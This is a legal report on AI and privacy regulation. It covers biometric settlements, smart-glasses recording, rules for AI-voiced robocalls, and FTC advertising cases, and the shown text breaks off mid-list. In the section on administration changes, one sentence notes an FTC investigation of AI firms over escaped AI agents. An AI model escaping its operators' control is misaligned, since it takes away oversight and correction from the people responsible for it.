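Even before the amendment, judges could award less than the maximum. The amendment still leaves a popular product with substantial risk, since 10,000 people with negligence claims could together seek $10 million. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle an Illinois class action over face recognition in photographs, and each person who claimed received roughly $400.

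### The Texas settlements

Texas also requires notice and consent before a company captures a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, but each violation can cost up to $25,000.

The Texas attorney general sued Meta in 2022 over a Facebook feature that scanned faces in uploaded photographs and suggested whom to tag. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years, without admitting wrongdoing. It had already shut the feature down in November 2021 and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates, so the Illinois case probably did more to end the feature than the Texas one.

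In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle three disputes, over location tracking, private browsing, and the collection of voiceprints and face geometry through products such as Google Photos and Google Assistant. It is not publicly known how much of the payment was for biometrics. Google did not admit wrongdoing and said it did not have to change its products.

The two payments show that a state can make a biometric violation expensive years later, but they did little to change what either company was selling at the time. A Texas amendment effective from January 2026 bars companies from inferring consent merely because someone's picture is online, unless that person posted it. It also exempts the training of AI models that nobody uses to identify particular people.

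### Clearview AI

By 2024, the US company Clearview AI had copied more than 30 billion photographs of faces from social media and other websites. It computed a template from each face and sold police forces a search engine that matches a stranger's photo to others online. Several European authorities found that Clearview had no legal ground for collecting the pictures and did not qualify for any exception that allows the processing of biometric data.

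| Country | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | 2022 |
| France | €20 million, plus €5.2 million for ignoring the order | 2022 and 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches | 2024 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | 2022, under appeal |

The EU fines come to almost €96 million, and regulators also ordered Clearview to stop collecting residents' data and delete what it held. Clearview has no office in Europe and maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it. France later penalised Clearview for non-compliance, which suggests that the first French fine achieved little. The Dutch authority has considered holding Clearview's directors personally liable, which might work better because directors who travel to Europe could face enforcement there.

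In Britain a tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because it found that Clearview served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies, whose activities British data protection law did not cover. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that a private company is not exempt from the law just because its customers are foreign governments, and that Clearview's service was related to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide Clearview's appeal against the fine itself.

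American plaintiffs got less money but a clearer change to Clearview's business. In 2022 the company settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union under the Illinois law. It agreed not to sell its face database to most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States, and not to do business with Illinois police or other state agencies for five years.

In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement in a separate class action that gave the class a 23 percent stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million at the company's estimated value of $225 million. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. People whose face images it collected without permission will receive more if the business does well, which is one reason more than twenty attorneys general objected.

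### Orders to destroy a model

A company that pays a fine can still keep the model it built. Since 2019 the FTC has sometimes demanded that companies also destroy the model, on the theory that nobody should profit from data they obtained unlawfully.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition software, which it sold to businesses. The FTC alleged that it had misled customers about when it applied face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face templates it had made without express consent, and any model or algorithm developed even partly from users' biometric data. The company, by then called Paravision, said its newest model no longer relied on Ever photos, so it lost older versions but stayed in business.

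In 2022, WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo settled claims that their healthy-eating app had collected children's data without parents' permission. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

In a December 2023 order, the FTC extended the remedy to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition but had not built it. Rite Aid had run cameras in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC found that the system wrongly flagged customers, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC treated this as an unfair practice. It banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years, made it delete the images and any models derived from them, and required it to tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same. Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020.

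The FTC relies heavily on the company's word that it has complied. Everalbum had to state under penalty of perjury that it had destroyed the models. Companies under such orders must also keep records and answer the FTC's later requests for documents, and a false statement can bring prosecution or civil penalties. But FTC staff do not routinely search a company's servers for surviving copies, and they would struggle to detect a new model trained on an old one's output.

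The FTC has never formally given up the remedy, but it seems less eager to use it. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its owner, Match, over nearly three million users' photos that OkCupid had given to the AI company Clarifai years earlier. The settlement forbids the two companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, but it imposes no fine and does not require anyone to destroy a model. Clarifai was not a party, which partly explains why no model had to be destroyed, although in earlier cases the FTC had made companies pursue data they had passed on.

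### Smart glasses

Camera glasses, which are already on sale, raise the same problems as the wearable. Meta sells the best-known models with Ray-Ban and Oakley. They have cameras and microphones, answer questions about what the wearer sees, and show a small white light when taking pictures.

Hamburg's data protection authority took apart a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses and published its report on 10 September 2026. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) gives the main findings. The indicator light was almost invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. On second-generation glasses, it stayed off when the wearer only asked the assistant about the surroundings. Covering the light is supposed to disable the camera, but the glasses check for this only when a video starts, so a wearer can cover it a moment later and keep recording.

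*EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) cites a survey by HateAid, a German group that campaigns against digital violence, in which 61 percent of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal. HateAid had a stake in the result because it wants the glasses off the market, but the laboratory tests support it.

The Hamburg investigators also found database tables with names such as "face_group" in the companion app. The tables were empty, and the investigators could not confirm that the glasses identified anyone. But WIRED magazine and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had reported in June 2026 that users could trigger face recognition software in the product. Meta changed the software later that month.

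In Europe, a wearer's duties depend on how they use the glasses. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal activity, and an EDPB statement of 13 October 2026 gives filming family and friends as an example. Someone who posts the footage publicly, or records at work, becomes legally responsible for it. The manufacturer cannot pass its own obligations to the wearer in either case.

Hamburg went further, concluding that a wearer who leaves Meta's AI training setting on loses the household exemption and becomes jointly responsible with Meta for bystanders' data. It found that neither consent nor legitimate interests would usually justify that training, because bystanders don't know about it and cannot object in time. The Cologne court that allowed Meta to train on public posts had relied on users' ability to opt out, which people on a street do not have. Hamburg's reasoning about bystanders is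 persuasive, but its treatment of wearers is harsh, because Meta turns the setting on by default and few buyers will realise that it makes them legally responsible for strangers' data. Hamburg also made some allowance for blind users, whose need for help with navigation could outweigh a bystander's interest in particular cases.

Regulators have mostly issued warnings so far, while campaigners have taken legal action. In August 2026 HateAid filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers. On 19 November the Dutch data protection authority, which had examined six models, advised consumers not to buy camera glasses for general use for now. Five days later Germany's consumer federation took action over the glasses, arguing that Ray-Ban had not told buyers that using them in public could break privacy law and accusing Meta of misleading advertising.

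The most consequential case may be in Amsterdam, where Dutch groups asked a court on 26 November to halt sales of Meta's glasses and bar the company from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that a ruling is due by 24 December. Germany could also try using its ban on recording devices disguised as everyday objects, which it applied to the Cayla doll. Meta's best defence would be that the light reveals the camera, but Hamburg's tests weaken that defence considerably.

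The EU's planned changes to the GDPR may help manufacturers. On 21 October the member states' governments agreed to drop the Commission's proposed unconditional right to object to AI training, which would leave the GDPR's existing, weaker right in place. The change would make little difference to bystanders who don't know they are being recorded, because they cannot object under either version.

A user sued Meta in California, alleging that his glasses recorded conversations when he had not said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. Hamburg's testers found such accidental activations rare, but they tested in a laboratory, while his complaint concerns daily use.

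### Designing the wearable for these rules

The invented wearable could avoid much of this trouble through design. It could stay off until its owner presses a button, then show a bright light and play a tone that others can hear. The EDPB recommends signals that are "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date". The software should block recording if the light fails or someone covers it at any point, which Meta's glasses did not do.

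Even a clear signal may not be enough in California, where a company would want evidence that everyone had agreed. Staying in a conversation after hearing an announcement can amount to consent, so a spoken notice offers more protection than a light. The vendor is safest if it transcribes speech on the device, deletes the audio immediately and has no right or technical ability to reuse the words. That would answer the plaintiffs' arguments under both the extension test and the capability test.

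The maker should leave out face recognition and speaker labels for anyone who has not signed up. Matching only the owner's voice is safer, although a plaintiff in Illinois could argue that the device must analyse a stranger's voice to decide that it belongs to someone else. The maker could avoid that argument by relying on the button, but it would then lose the recordings its engineers most want for training.

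## Phoning people with an AI voice

The wearable assistant also makes phone calls for its owner. In the United States, the main law on such calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Congress passed it after complaints about machines that dialled homes and played recorded sales pitches. It restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" but does not define either term.

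The restrictions protect mobile phones, home landlines and a few special lines, such as emergency numbers and hospital rooms, but not ordinary business landlines. The wearable can therefore ring a restaurant's landline to book a table without prior consent. But if a food truck's owner answers on a mobile, the restrictions apply, so the software would need to check the type of line before dialling.

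Who makes the call also matters. When the FCC considered several calling and texting apps in 2015, it looked at who chose the recipient and the timing. Under that approach, an owner who tells the wearable to phone her dentist is usually the caller. The maker would be the caller if it used the same voice to offer its customers an upgrade.

### Consent, identification and damages

The consent a caller needs depends on the purpose of the call and the type of line.

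| Call with an artificial or prerecorded voice | To a mobile phone | To a home landline |
|---|---|---|
| Sales call | Written consent | Written consent |
| Information, such as an appointment reminder | Consent, which can be oral | No consent needed for up to three calls in 30 days |
| Political call | Consent, which can be oral | No consent needed for up to three calls in 30 days |
| Emergency call | No consent needed | No consent needed |

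Someone who gives a clinic a mobile number has generally agreed to reminders from it. For sales calls, FCC rules require a signed agreement that names the seller and the phone number, though an online form can count as signed. The seller may not make consent a condition of buying something.

The FCC tried to tighten this rule because comparison websites were getting consumers to tick one box and selling that consent to dozens of companies. Its new rule would have required consumers to consent to each seller separately. A federal appeals court struck it down on 24 January 2025, days before it was due to take effect, so a single tick can still cover a long list of "marketing partners". Insurance Journal's *Insurance Group Touts Major Victory Over FCC Rule* (2025) attributes the case to a coalition of more than 50 firms.

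Every artificial-voice message must begin by naming the business responsible for it, and the caller must also give a phone number. Within two seconds of that introduction, a sales message must offer an automated way to opt out by voice or key press. People can also withdraw consent by any other reasonable means, so an AI agent that hears "please stop calling me" should treat that as a withdrawal and not try to change the person's mind.

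Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or for their actual loss if it is larger. A court can triple the award if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. If a gym used an AI voice to offer a discount to 10,000 former members on their mobiles without anyone's written consent, one call to each could make it liable for $5 million, or $15 million if a court tripled the awards.

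- At the basic rate, it owes 10,000 × $500 = $5 million.
- At the tripled rate, it owes 10,000 × $1,500 = $15 million.

A company would owe nothing under this provision if its staff dialled the same numbers by hand and spoke to people themselves, although the separate Do Not Call rules might apply. The Act doesn't cap total damages. In 2019 an Oregon jury found that ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products, had made about 1.85 million unlawful recorded calls, making the damages $925 million at the basic rate. An appeals court later told the trial judge to consider whether so large a sum was unconstitutional.

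### The 2024 ruling on AI voices

In February 2024 the FCC unanimously confirmed that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act because no person is speaking the words (*Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, 2024). A federal appeals court had described artificial voices in similar terms in 2023. The FCC saw itself as confirming existing law, so the ruling took effect on the day of its release. No commenter opposed its conclusions.

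The ruling covers conversational agents as well as cloned recordings. The FCC refused to make an exception for technology that is claimed to be equivalent to a live agent. It relied partly on a 2020 decision about soundboards, which let a human operator listen to the other person and reply by clicking on recorded clips. The FCC had held that the Act applies to these calls despite the operator's presence, so calls in which software chooses every word are unlikely to fall outside it.

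The ruling doesn't cover inbound calls because the Act applies to people who "make" or "initiate" calls. A company can therefore have an AI answer its phones without asking callers for consent under this Act. It may still face wiretap claims like those Google and ConverseNow are fighting over recorded customer calls.

The FCC's reasoning fits some calls badly. When software translates a human agent's words into another language, the listener hears a synthetic voice even though a person is speaking. Taken literally, the ruling would also require someone who cannot speak and types words for a synthetic voice to get a friend's consent before calling the friend's mobile. The FCC saw this problem and in August 2024 proposed to exempt calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities.

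The ruling also leaves the Act's exemptions in place. Cooley noted in 2024 that the ruling might not stop someone from faking voices in a political campaign, because noncommercial calls are often exempt. An AI-voiced political message to a home landline is still lawful without consent if the caller stays within the exemption's limits.

### The Biden voice clone in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It advised them to skip the primary and "save" their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with AI. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the calls.

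US phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN that is meant to catch false caller ID numbers. The company where a call starts signs it digitally and marks how far it trusts the caller. The highest mark means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. Lingo Telecom, which put Kramer's calls on the network, gave them the highest mark without making that check, so the system certified the false number as genuine.

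Investigators found the source through traceback, which an industry group coordinates. The group asks the company that delivered a suspicious call which company it came from, then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the start of the chain. The digital signatures help by identifying the originating company. The traceback led to Lingo and its customer Life Corporation, a Texas calling company, and the FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter on 6 February. Kramer's role became public that month after the magician spoke to NBC News.

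The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for falsifying the caller ID. Lingo had settled a month earlier for $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed, and agreed to check its customers' information more thoroughly. Neither penalty was for using an AI voice, and the FCC could have brought the same cases if Kramer had hired a human impressionist.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and his defence argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not approved it. A jury acquitted him in June 2025. In a civil case that the League of Women Voters helped bring, a federal court ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters, and he said he would not pay.

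Lingo's $1 million is the only substantial sum anyone is known to have agreed to pay. Since *FCC v. AT&T*, Kramer owes nothing on the FCC's fine unless the Justice Department sues him and wins.

An earlier case shows that the FCC could punish this kind of call under the Act without any ruling on AI. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent recorded calls to voters in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest or debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the Act for calling people without consent, according to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026).

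### Disclosure rules and McLaughlin

An AI caller must identify the business behind the call, but current federal rules do not require it to disclose that the voice is synthetic. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring that disclosure at the start of each call. When asking people for consent, companies would also have had to tell them that their consent might cover AI calls.

That second requirement would have closed a gap. A bank that got customers' consent years ago for recorded fraud alerts can probably rely on it today to have a conversational agent phone them. The FCC asked whether such old consents should remain valid, because many large companies depend on them.

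Consumer Reports and AARP, which represents older Americans, supported the proposal, while political consultants opposed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* (2024). The FCC has not finalized the proposal. A bill in Congress would require a similar disclosure.

The FCC has since moved towards looser rules. In October 2025 it proposed dropping the automated opt-out for artificial-voice sales calls, which the Consumer Federation of America (2025) compared to removing a "click to cancel" button. It has also postponed until 31 January 2027 a rule that would let people stop all of a company's automated calls and texts with one request. Until then, someone who opts out of a pharmacy's refill reminders may still get its automated calls on other subjects.

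A company defending a private lawsuit can now also challenge the FCC's reading of the Act. Under a federal statute called the Hobbs Act, challenges to FCC orders must be filed in a federal appeals court within 60 days, and many trial judges had treated any order that survived as binding. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unwanted faxes, that parties can dispute an FCC interpretation in a private suit. The trial judge must give the FCC's view respect but interpret the law independently.

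Courts soon began to depart from FCC interpretations. In July 2025 a federal judge in Illinois held that a text message is not a "telephone call" under the Act's Do Not Call provision, although the FCC has long treated texts as calls. A judge in Oregon held the opposite the same month. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that the Act does not require written consent even for recorded sales calls, in a case about a pest-control customer who had given the company his mobile number. In those three states, a company that uses AI for sales calls can now argue that customers consent by giving it their number.

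The AI ruling is easier to defend, since "artificial voice" naturally describes synthetic speech and a court could reach the FCC's conclusion on its own. Defendants have a slightly better argument when the caller is a conversational agent. The provision on home landlines covers using an artificial voice "to deliver a message", and a company could argue that an agent holding a conversation is not delivering one. The provision on mobile phones doesn't contain those words, so the argument would not help with most calls.

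### Political calls without consent

On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use AI or recorded voices to call mobile phones without the recipient's consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the conditions the group proposed. Each caller could call a number up to three times in 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list. The calls would have to be free to the recipient. These are largely the conditions that already apply to political calls to home landlines.

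ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported that the group's president, David McIntosh, argued that the FCC already exempts some calls to mobiles about package deliveries and bank accounts, and that political speech deserves at least equal treatment. The group also said AI callers could reach voters in more languages. The group has a point about consistency, since few people now have a landline and the distinction between landlines and mobiles dates from 1991.

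Opponents worried about the number of calls and about deception. The three-call limit would apply to each caller separately, so twenty campaigns and committees could make sixty calls to the same voter in a month. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three FCC commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice told Swenson that an AI system talking with voters could make false promises about a candidate. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that nobody has a workable definition of a political call.

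The free-speech argument is weaker than it first appears. In 2020, political consultants argued before the Supreme Court that the ban on automated calls to mobiles violated the First Amendment. The Court found that an exemption for calls collecting government debts was unconstitutional because it favoured speech on one subject, so it removed the exemption and kept the ban. A new exemption for political calls would also favour speech on one subject, although supporters could reply that the delivery exemption does the same.

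If the FCC granted the request, its decision would probably be less vulnerable under *McLaughlin* than the AI ruling is. Congress expressly gave the FCC power to exempt free calls to mobiles, so a judge would review how the FCC used that power, not just how it read the Act.

Club for Growth had wanted a decision in time for the midterm elections, but the petition was still undecided on 30 October, four days before the vote. AI-voiced political calls to mobile phones therefore still needed consent as the campaign ended.

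### Lawful callers and scammers

Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 per person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). The call-blocking company YouMail, which compiled that figure, counted an average of about 4.4 billion a month in 2024. These totals are a poor test of the FCC's ruling because they combine pharmacy reminders with fraud and do not separate AI voices from ordinary recordings. A large drop in scams might not show up if lawful calls rose at the same time. Still, nothing in the totals suggests that the ruling had much effect on overall volume.

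Lawful callers seem to take the Act seriously. Political consultants lobbied against disclosure, an insurance coalition went to court over consent, and Club for Growth asked for permission before calling mobiles. They would have had little reason to do so if they meant to ignore the rules. Companies that sell AI calling software also advise their customers on compliance. One founder, Shankaran, tells businesses that an agent should introduce itself as an automated assistant and name the company. (The FTC has sued one such seller, Air AI, but over how it promoted its software.) These companies have assets and reputations to protect, and damages of $500 a call could ruin them.

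Fraudsters have little reason to worry about consent rules, since they are already breaking more serious laws. Many operate abroad, and those who are fined rarely pay. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government collected none of the robocall penalties it imposed in 2023. The FCC referred nine cases to the Justice Department between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively tried to collect in two. Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, though the scammers most often made contact by text.

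Caller authentication has had more effect. The Congressional Research Service credits it with helping to cut spoofed and illegal calls by about 11 percent between 2021 and 2022. But phone companies fully sign only about 45 percent of call traffic, partly because smaller carriers still use older equipment that cannot carry the signatures. A signature also does not verify the voice, so a verified call can still come from an AI pretending to be someone's grandson.

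The FCC's strongest tool is its power to get phone companies' calls blocked. Providers must describe their anti-robocall measures in an FCC database, and other companies may not accept calls from a provider that the FCC has removed from it. In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 providers that had appeared in tracebacks, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. Removal stops a provider's traffic without the need to collect a fine, even if the scammer is abroad. But new providers can replace those removed, and the remaining ones may not know who their customers are. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said in April 2026 that some providers were not doing enough to vet customers (Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*), and the FCC is considering what customer information they should have to collect.

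*Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC also voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers. Scammers can look for numbers elsewhere, so the effect will depend largely on whether the remaining providers make the check that Lingo skipped.

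## Advertising what an AI product can do

Under US law, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the maker of the wearable assistant advertised 95 percent accurate transcription without having measured it, the claim would be deceptive even if a later test confirmed the figure.

The evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. An advertiser that writes "clinical trials show" needs clinical trials. For other claims, the FTC considers the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of gathering evidence and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable. Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, needs no evidence because reasonable buyers don't take it literally. "Your brilliant new companion" is puffery, but the company would need evidence for "books tables as reliably as a human assistant".

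| Claim | Evidence the company would need |
|---|---|
| "95% accurate" | Tests of the current version on the kind of speech its customers will record |
| "Resellers earn $2,000 a month" | Written records of what earlier buyers earned, and how many of them earned that much |
| "Replaces your lawyer" | A comparison with qualified lawyers doing the same work |

The FTC has not set a fixed test for AI performance. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects that advertisers will need details of how they trained and tested the model.

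### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases. Three concerned schemes that promised people an income from online shops supposedly run with AI. The others were against Rytr, which made an AI writing tool, and DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer".

DoNotPay told customers they could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence. The order became final in early 2025.

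DoNotPay could have tested the claim by giving the same real disputes to its software and to practising lawyers, then asking other lawyers to grade the results without knowing who produced them. A high score on a bar exam would not have been enough, because customers need a document that fits the facts of their case and the court that will hear it.

The order lets DoNotPay keep selling the same software. The FTC took a similar approach to Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools; IntelliVision, which advertised face recognition free of racial and gender bias; and accessiBe, which sold a tool for making websites accessible to disabled people. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, describes cases like DoNotPay and Evolv as ordinary deception cases, because a claim to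 replace a lawyer or detect weapons is specific enough to prove false.

### Workado's 98 percent

Workado sold an AI Content Detector, which judged whether a person or an AI program had written a text. The company advertised more than 98 percent accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the model could accurately classify only academic writing, although customers mostly submitted marketing text. On non-academic text written by AI, it was right about 53 percent of the time. Inside Global Tech (2025) reports that the model was trained on academic abstracts and ChatGPT output, while Workado had advertised training on blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

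An accuracy figure depends heavily on what is in the test sample. Suppose a detector is right on 98 percent of academic texts and 53 percent of everything else. Its maker could report any of the following results.

| Academic texts in the sample | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 50% | 75.5% |
| 10% | 57.5% |
| None | 53% |

The third figure, for example, is 0.1 × 98 plus 0.9 × 53. Every row accurately measures the same product, but all except the last two would mislead a marketing agency. The sample therefore has to resemble customers' submissions in subject, length, language and the AI programs used to write them.

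The test also has to include human writing. The 53 percent figure covers only AI-written text, and a detector that labelled everything as AI would score 100 percent on such a test. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, with a detector that catches 98 percent of the AI-written essays but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It will flag 98 AI-written essays and 45 human-written ones, so almost a third of its flags will be wrong. "98 percent accurate" would be a poor description of this detector, even though the number came from a real test.

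Scores from small samples are also imprecise. A detector that gets 49 of 50 documents right scores 98 percent, but its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 89 percent.

Test results also go out of date. Workado's order requires evidence that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", which CyberScoop takes to mean that the company must repeat its tests as new AI models appear. Likewise, if the wearable's maker replaces the cloud model in April, a transcription figure from March may no longer be true.

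Workado settled without paying anything, and the order became final in August 2025. The company must email its customers about the settlement, send the FTC compliance reports and keep its test evidence. Within a day of making a new claim about how well a detector works, it must describe the supporting evidence on its website. The website requirement may be the most useful, since it lets customers and competitors check the claim without waiting for the FTC. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions.

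### Earnings promises

Air AI sold conversational AI for business phone calls, along with coaching and licences to resell the product. The FTC sued it in August 2025, alleging that the company had promised buyers substantial earnings and then failed to honour its refund guarantees.

Earnings claims face a stricter rule than most advertising. The FTC's Business Opportunity Rule requires a seller to have written proof of an earnings claim at the time it is made. The seller must also give the buyer a statement showing, among other things, the number and percentage of earlier buyers who earned at least that much. One reseller's excellent month would not satisfy the rule. If a seller advertised earnings of $10,000 a month and only 3 of 400 buyers had earned that much, it would have to disclose that they were fewer than 1 percent.

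On 24 March 2026 the FTC filed an agreed order with Air AI's operators in federal court in Arizona. The order provides for an $18 million judgment, but the operators have to pay only $50,000 of it, within 60 days (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The FTC suspended the rest because they could not pay it, on condition that their sworn financial statements are accurate. Buyers will therefore recover less than 30 cents for every $100 of the judgment. The order's ban on selling business opportunities will probably protect more people than the payment compensates.

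Companies with money pay more in FTC cases. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a media conglomerate and two smaller firms that sold "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used AI to target people based on conversations picked up by their devices. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone, and that the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup and had falsely claimed that consumers agreed to the listening. The proposed orders require them to pay $930,000 in total. If the service had worked as advertised, it would have raised the wiretap problems that companies like Otter.ai face.

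### The same claims under EU law

The EU's main rule on misleading advertising is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It prohibits false or misleading claims that are likely to make an average consumer buy something they would not otherwise buy. Like US law, it allows obvious exaggeration. National authorities and courts can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader cannot supply enough.

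Workado would probably have lost a case over its 98 percent figure in either the United States or the EU. In the United States, a company breaks the law if it lacks evidence when it makes the claim. The EU consumer directive lets an authority ask for evidence during a case, so a trader has some chance to produce a test it ran after making the claim. The directive also protects only consumers, and many of Workado's customers were marketers buying for their work. Claims made to them would fall under a separate EU directive on advertising to businesses, which countries enforce in different ways. The FTC treats small businesses as consumers, so it could act for Air AI's buyers.

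European penalties can be much heavier. When authorities in several EU countries act together against a widespread breach of consumer law, the maximum fine each can impose must be at least 4 percent of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

European authorities can also act against an AI company for failing to tell users something important. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case against DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case without a fine after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings. DeepSeek had not made a similar effort to satisfy the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, probably because adding a warning was easier than accepting that European privacy law applied to it.

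### Rytr and the liability of toolmakers

Rytr was not accused of exaggerating what its product could do. Its writing assistant offered dozens of formats, including one for customer reviews. A subscriber could type a few words and get a detailed review containing facts they had not supplied. Entering only "dog shampoo", for instance, might produce a story about a pet's shinier coat. Some subscribers generated thousands of reviews.

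The FTC's 2024 complaint argued first that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others. Under this old doctrine, a manufacturer that supplies shops with falsely labelled goods is liable for deceiving the shoppers, even though it never deals with them. The complaint also argued that the service was an unfair practice because it could produce unlimited reviews without regard for their accuracy. Rytr settled, and the order, final in December 2024, barred it from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials.

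Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against the case. Ferguson argued that possible misuse was not proof of injury and warned that the case threatened "to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers". People could use Rytr to draft honest reviews, and the FTC had not identified any false review that had misled a consumer.

Under Chairman Ferguson, the FTC set the order aside in December 2025, concluding that the complaint had not described a violation of the FTC Act. According to DiResta, the agency reasoned that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing itself, that its product was not inherently deceptive, and that the complaint did not show Rytr knew or had reason to know that users would break the law. The agency also concluded that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting the public. Rytr consented to the change, according to JD Supra's *FTC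 Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*, so nobody was left to defend the order in court.

The reversal is right about the remedy, because a ban on every review-writing service would also have stopped customers with poor English from getting help with honest reviews. A narrower order could have limited how many reviews one subscriber could generate, or stopped the software from inventing details.

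The reasoning about knowledge is less convincing. Hardly anyone has thousands of honest reviews to write, so a company whose records show a customer generating that many has some reason to suspect fraud. Rytr's software also supplied the false details itself, which a word processor does not do. The FTC could have pleaded those facts as evidence of knowledge. Its reversal does not bind future commissions, which could still plead such facts in another case. No court has ruled on either theory.

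Users remain liable in the meantime. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 lets the agency seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly buy or sell fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. EU law also prohibits submitting false consumer reviews or commissioning others to do so. Neither rule clearly applies to a company that only supplies a general writing tool.

### From one administration to the next

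The Rytr reversal followed President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the FTC to review the previous administration's investigations and orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Under Lina Khan, its chair until January 2025, the FTC had been willing to restrict AI products on the ground that they made harm easy, as with Rytr. Under Ferguson, it generally looks for a specific false claim.

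The change is smaller in advertising cases. All five commissioners had supported the DoNotPay case, and Ferguson's FTC announced the Workado settlement in April 2025 and sued Air AI that August. DiResta describes the new approach as "narrower – but not passive". Companies face much the same risk as before if they lie about their AI products, but less if their customers misuse them. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over escaped AI agents does not fit this pattern neatly.

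On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement by a vote of 2–0. Under it, the agency could treat the way a company trained its model as deceptive, even if the company never made a specific false claim about the model.

### The case against hidden steering

The executive order behind the proposal, issued in December 2025, gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, so the proposal arrived about sixteen weeks late. The FTC's argument has five steps:

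1. AI companies advertise their systems as trying to give the best answer they can within the limits of the technology.
2. Consumers believe this and rely on the answers, mostly without checking them.
3. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue some other aim, such as an ideological one, therefore misleads consumers about something that matters to them.
4. The company's motive is irrelevant, so it cannot defend itself by pointing out that a state law required the change.
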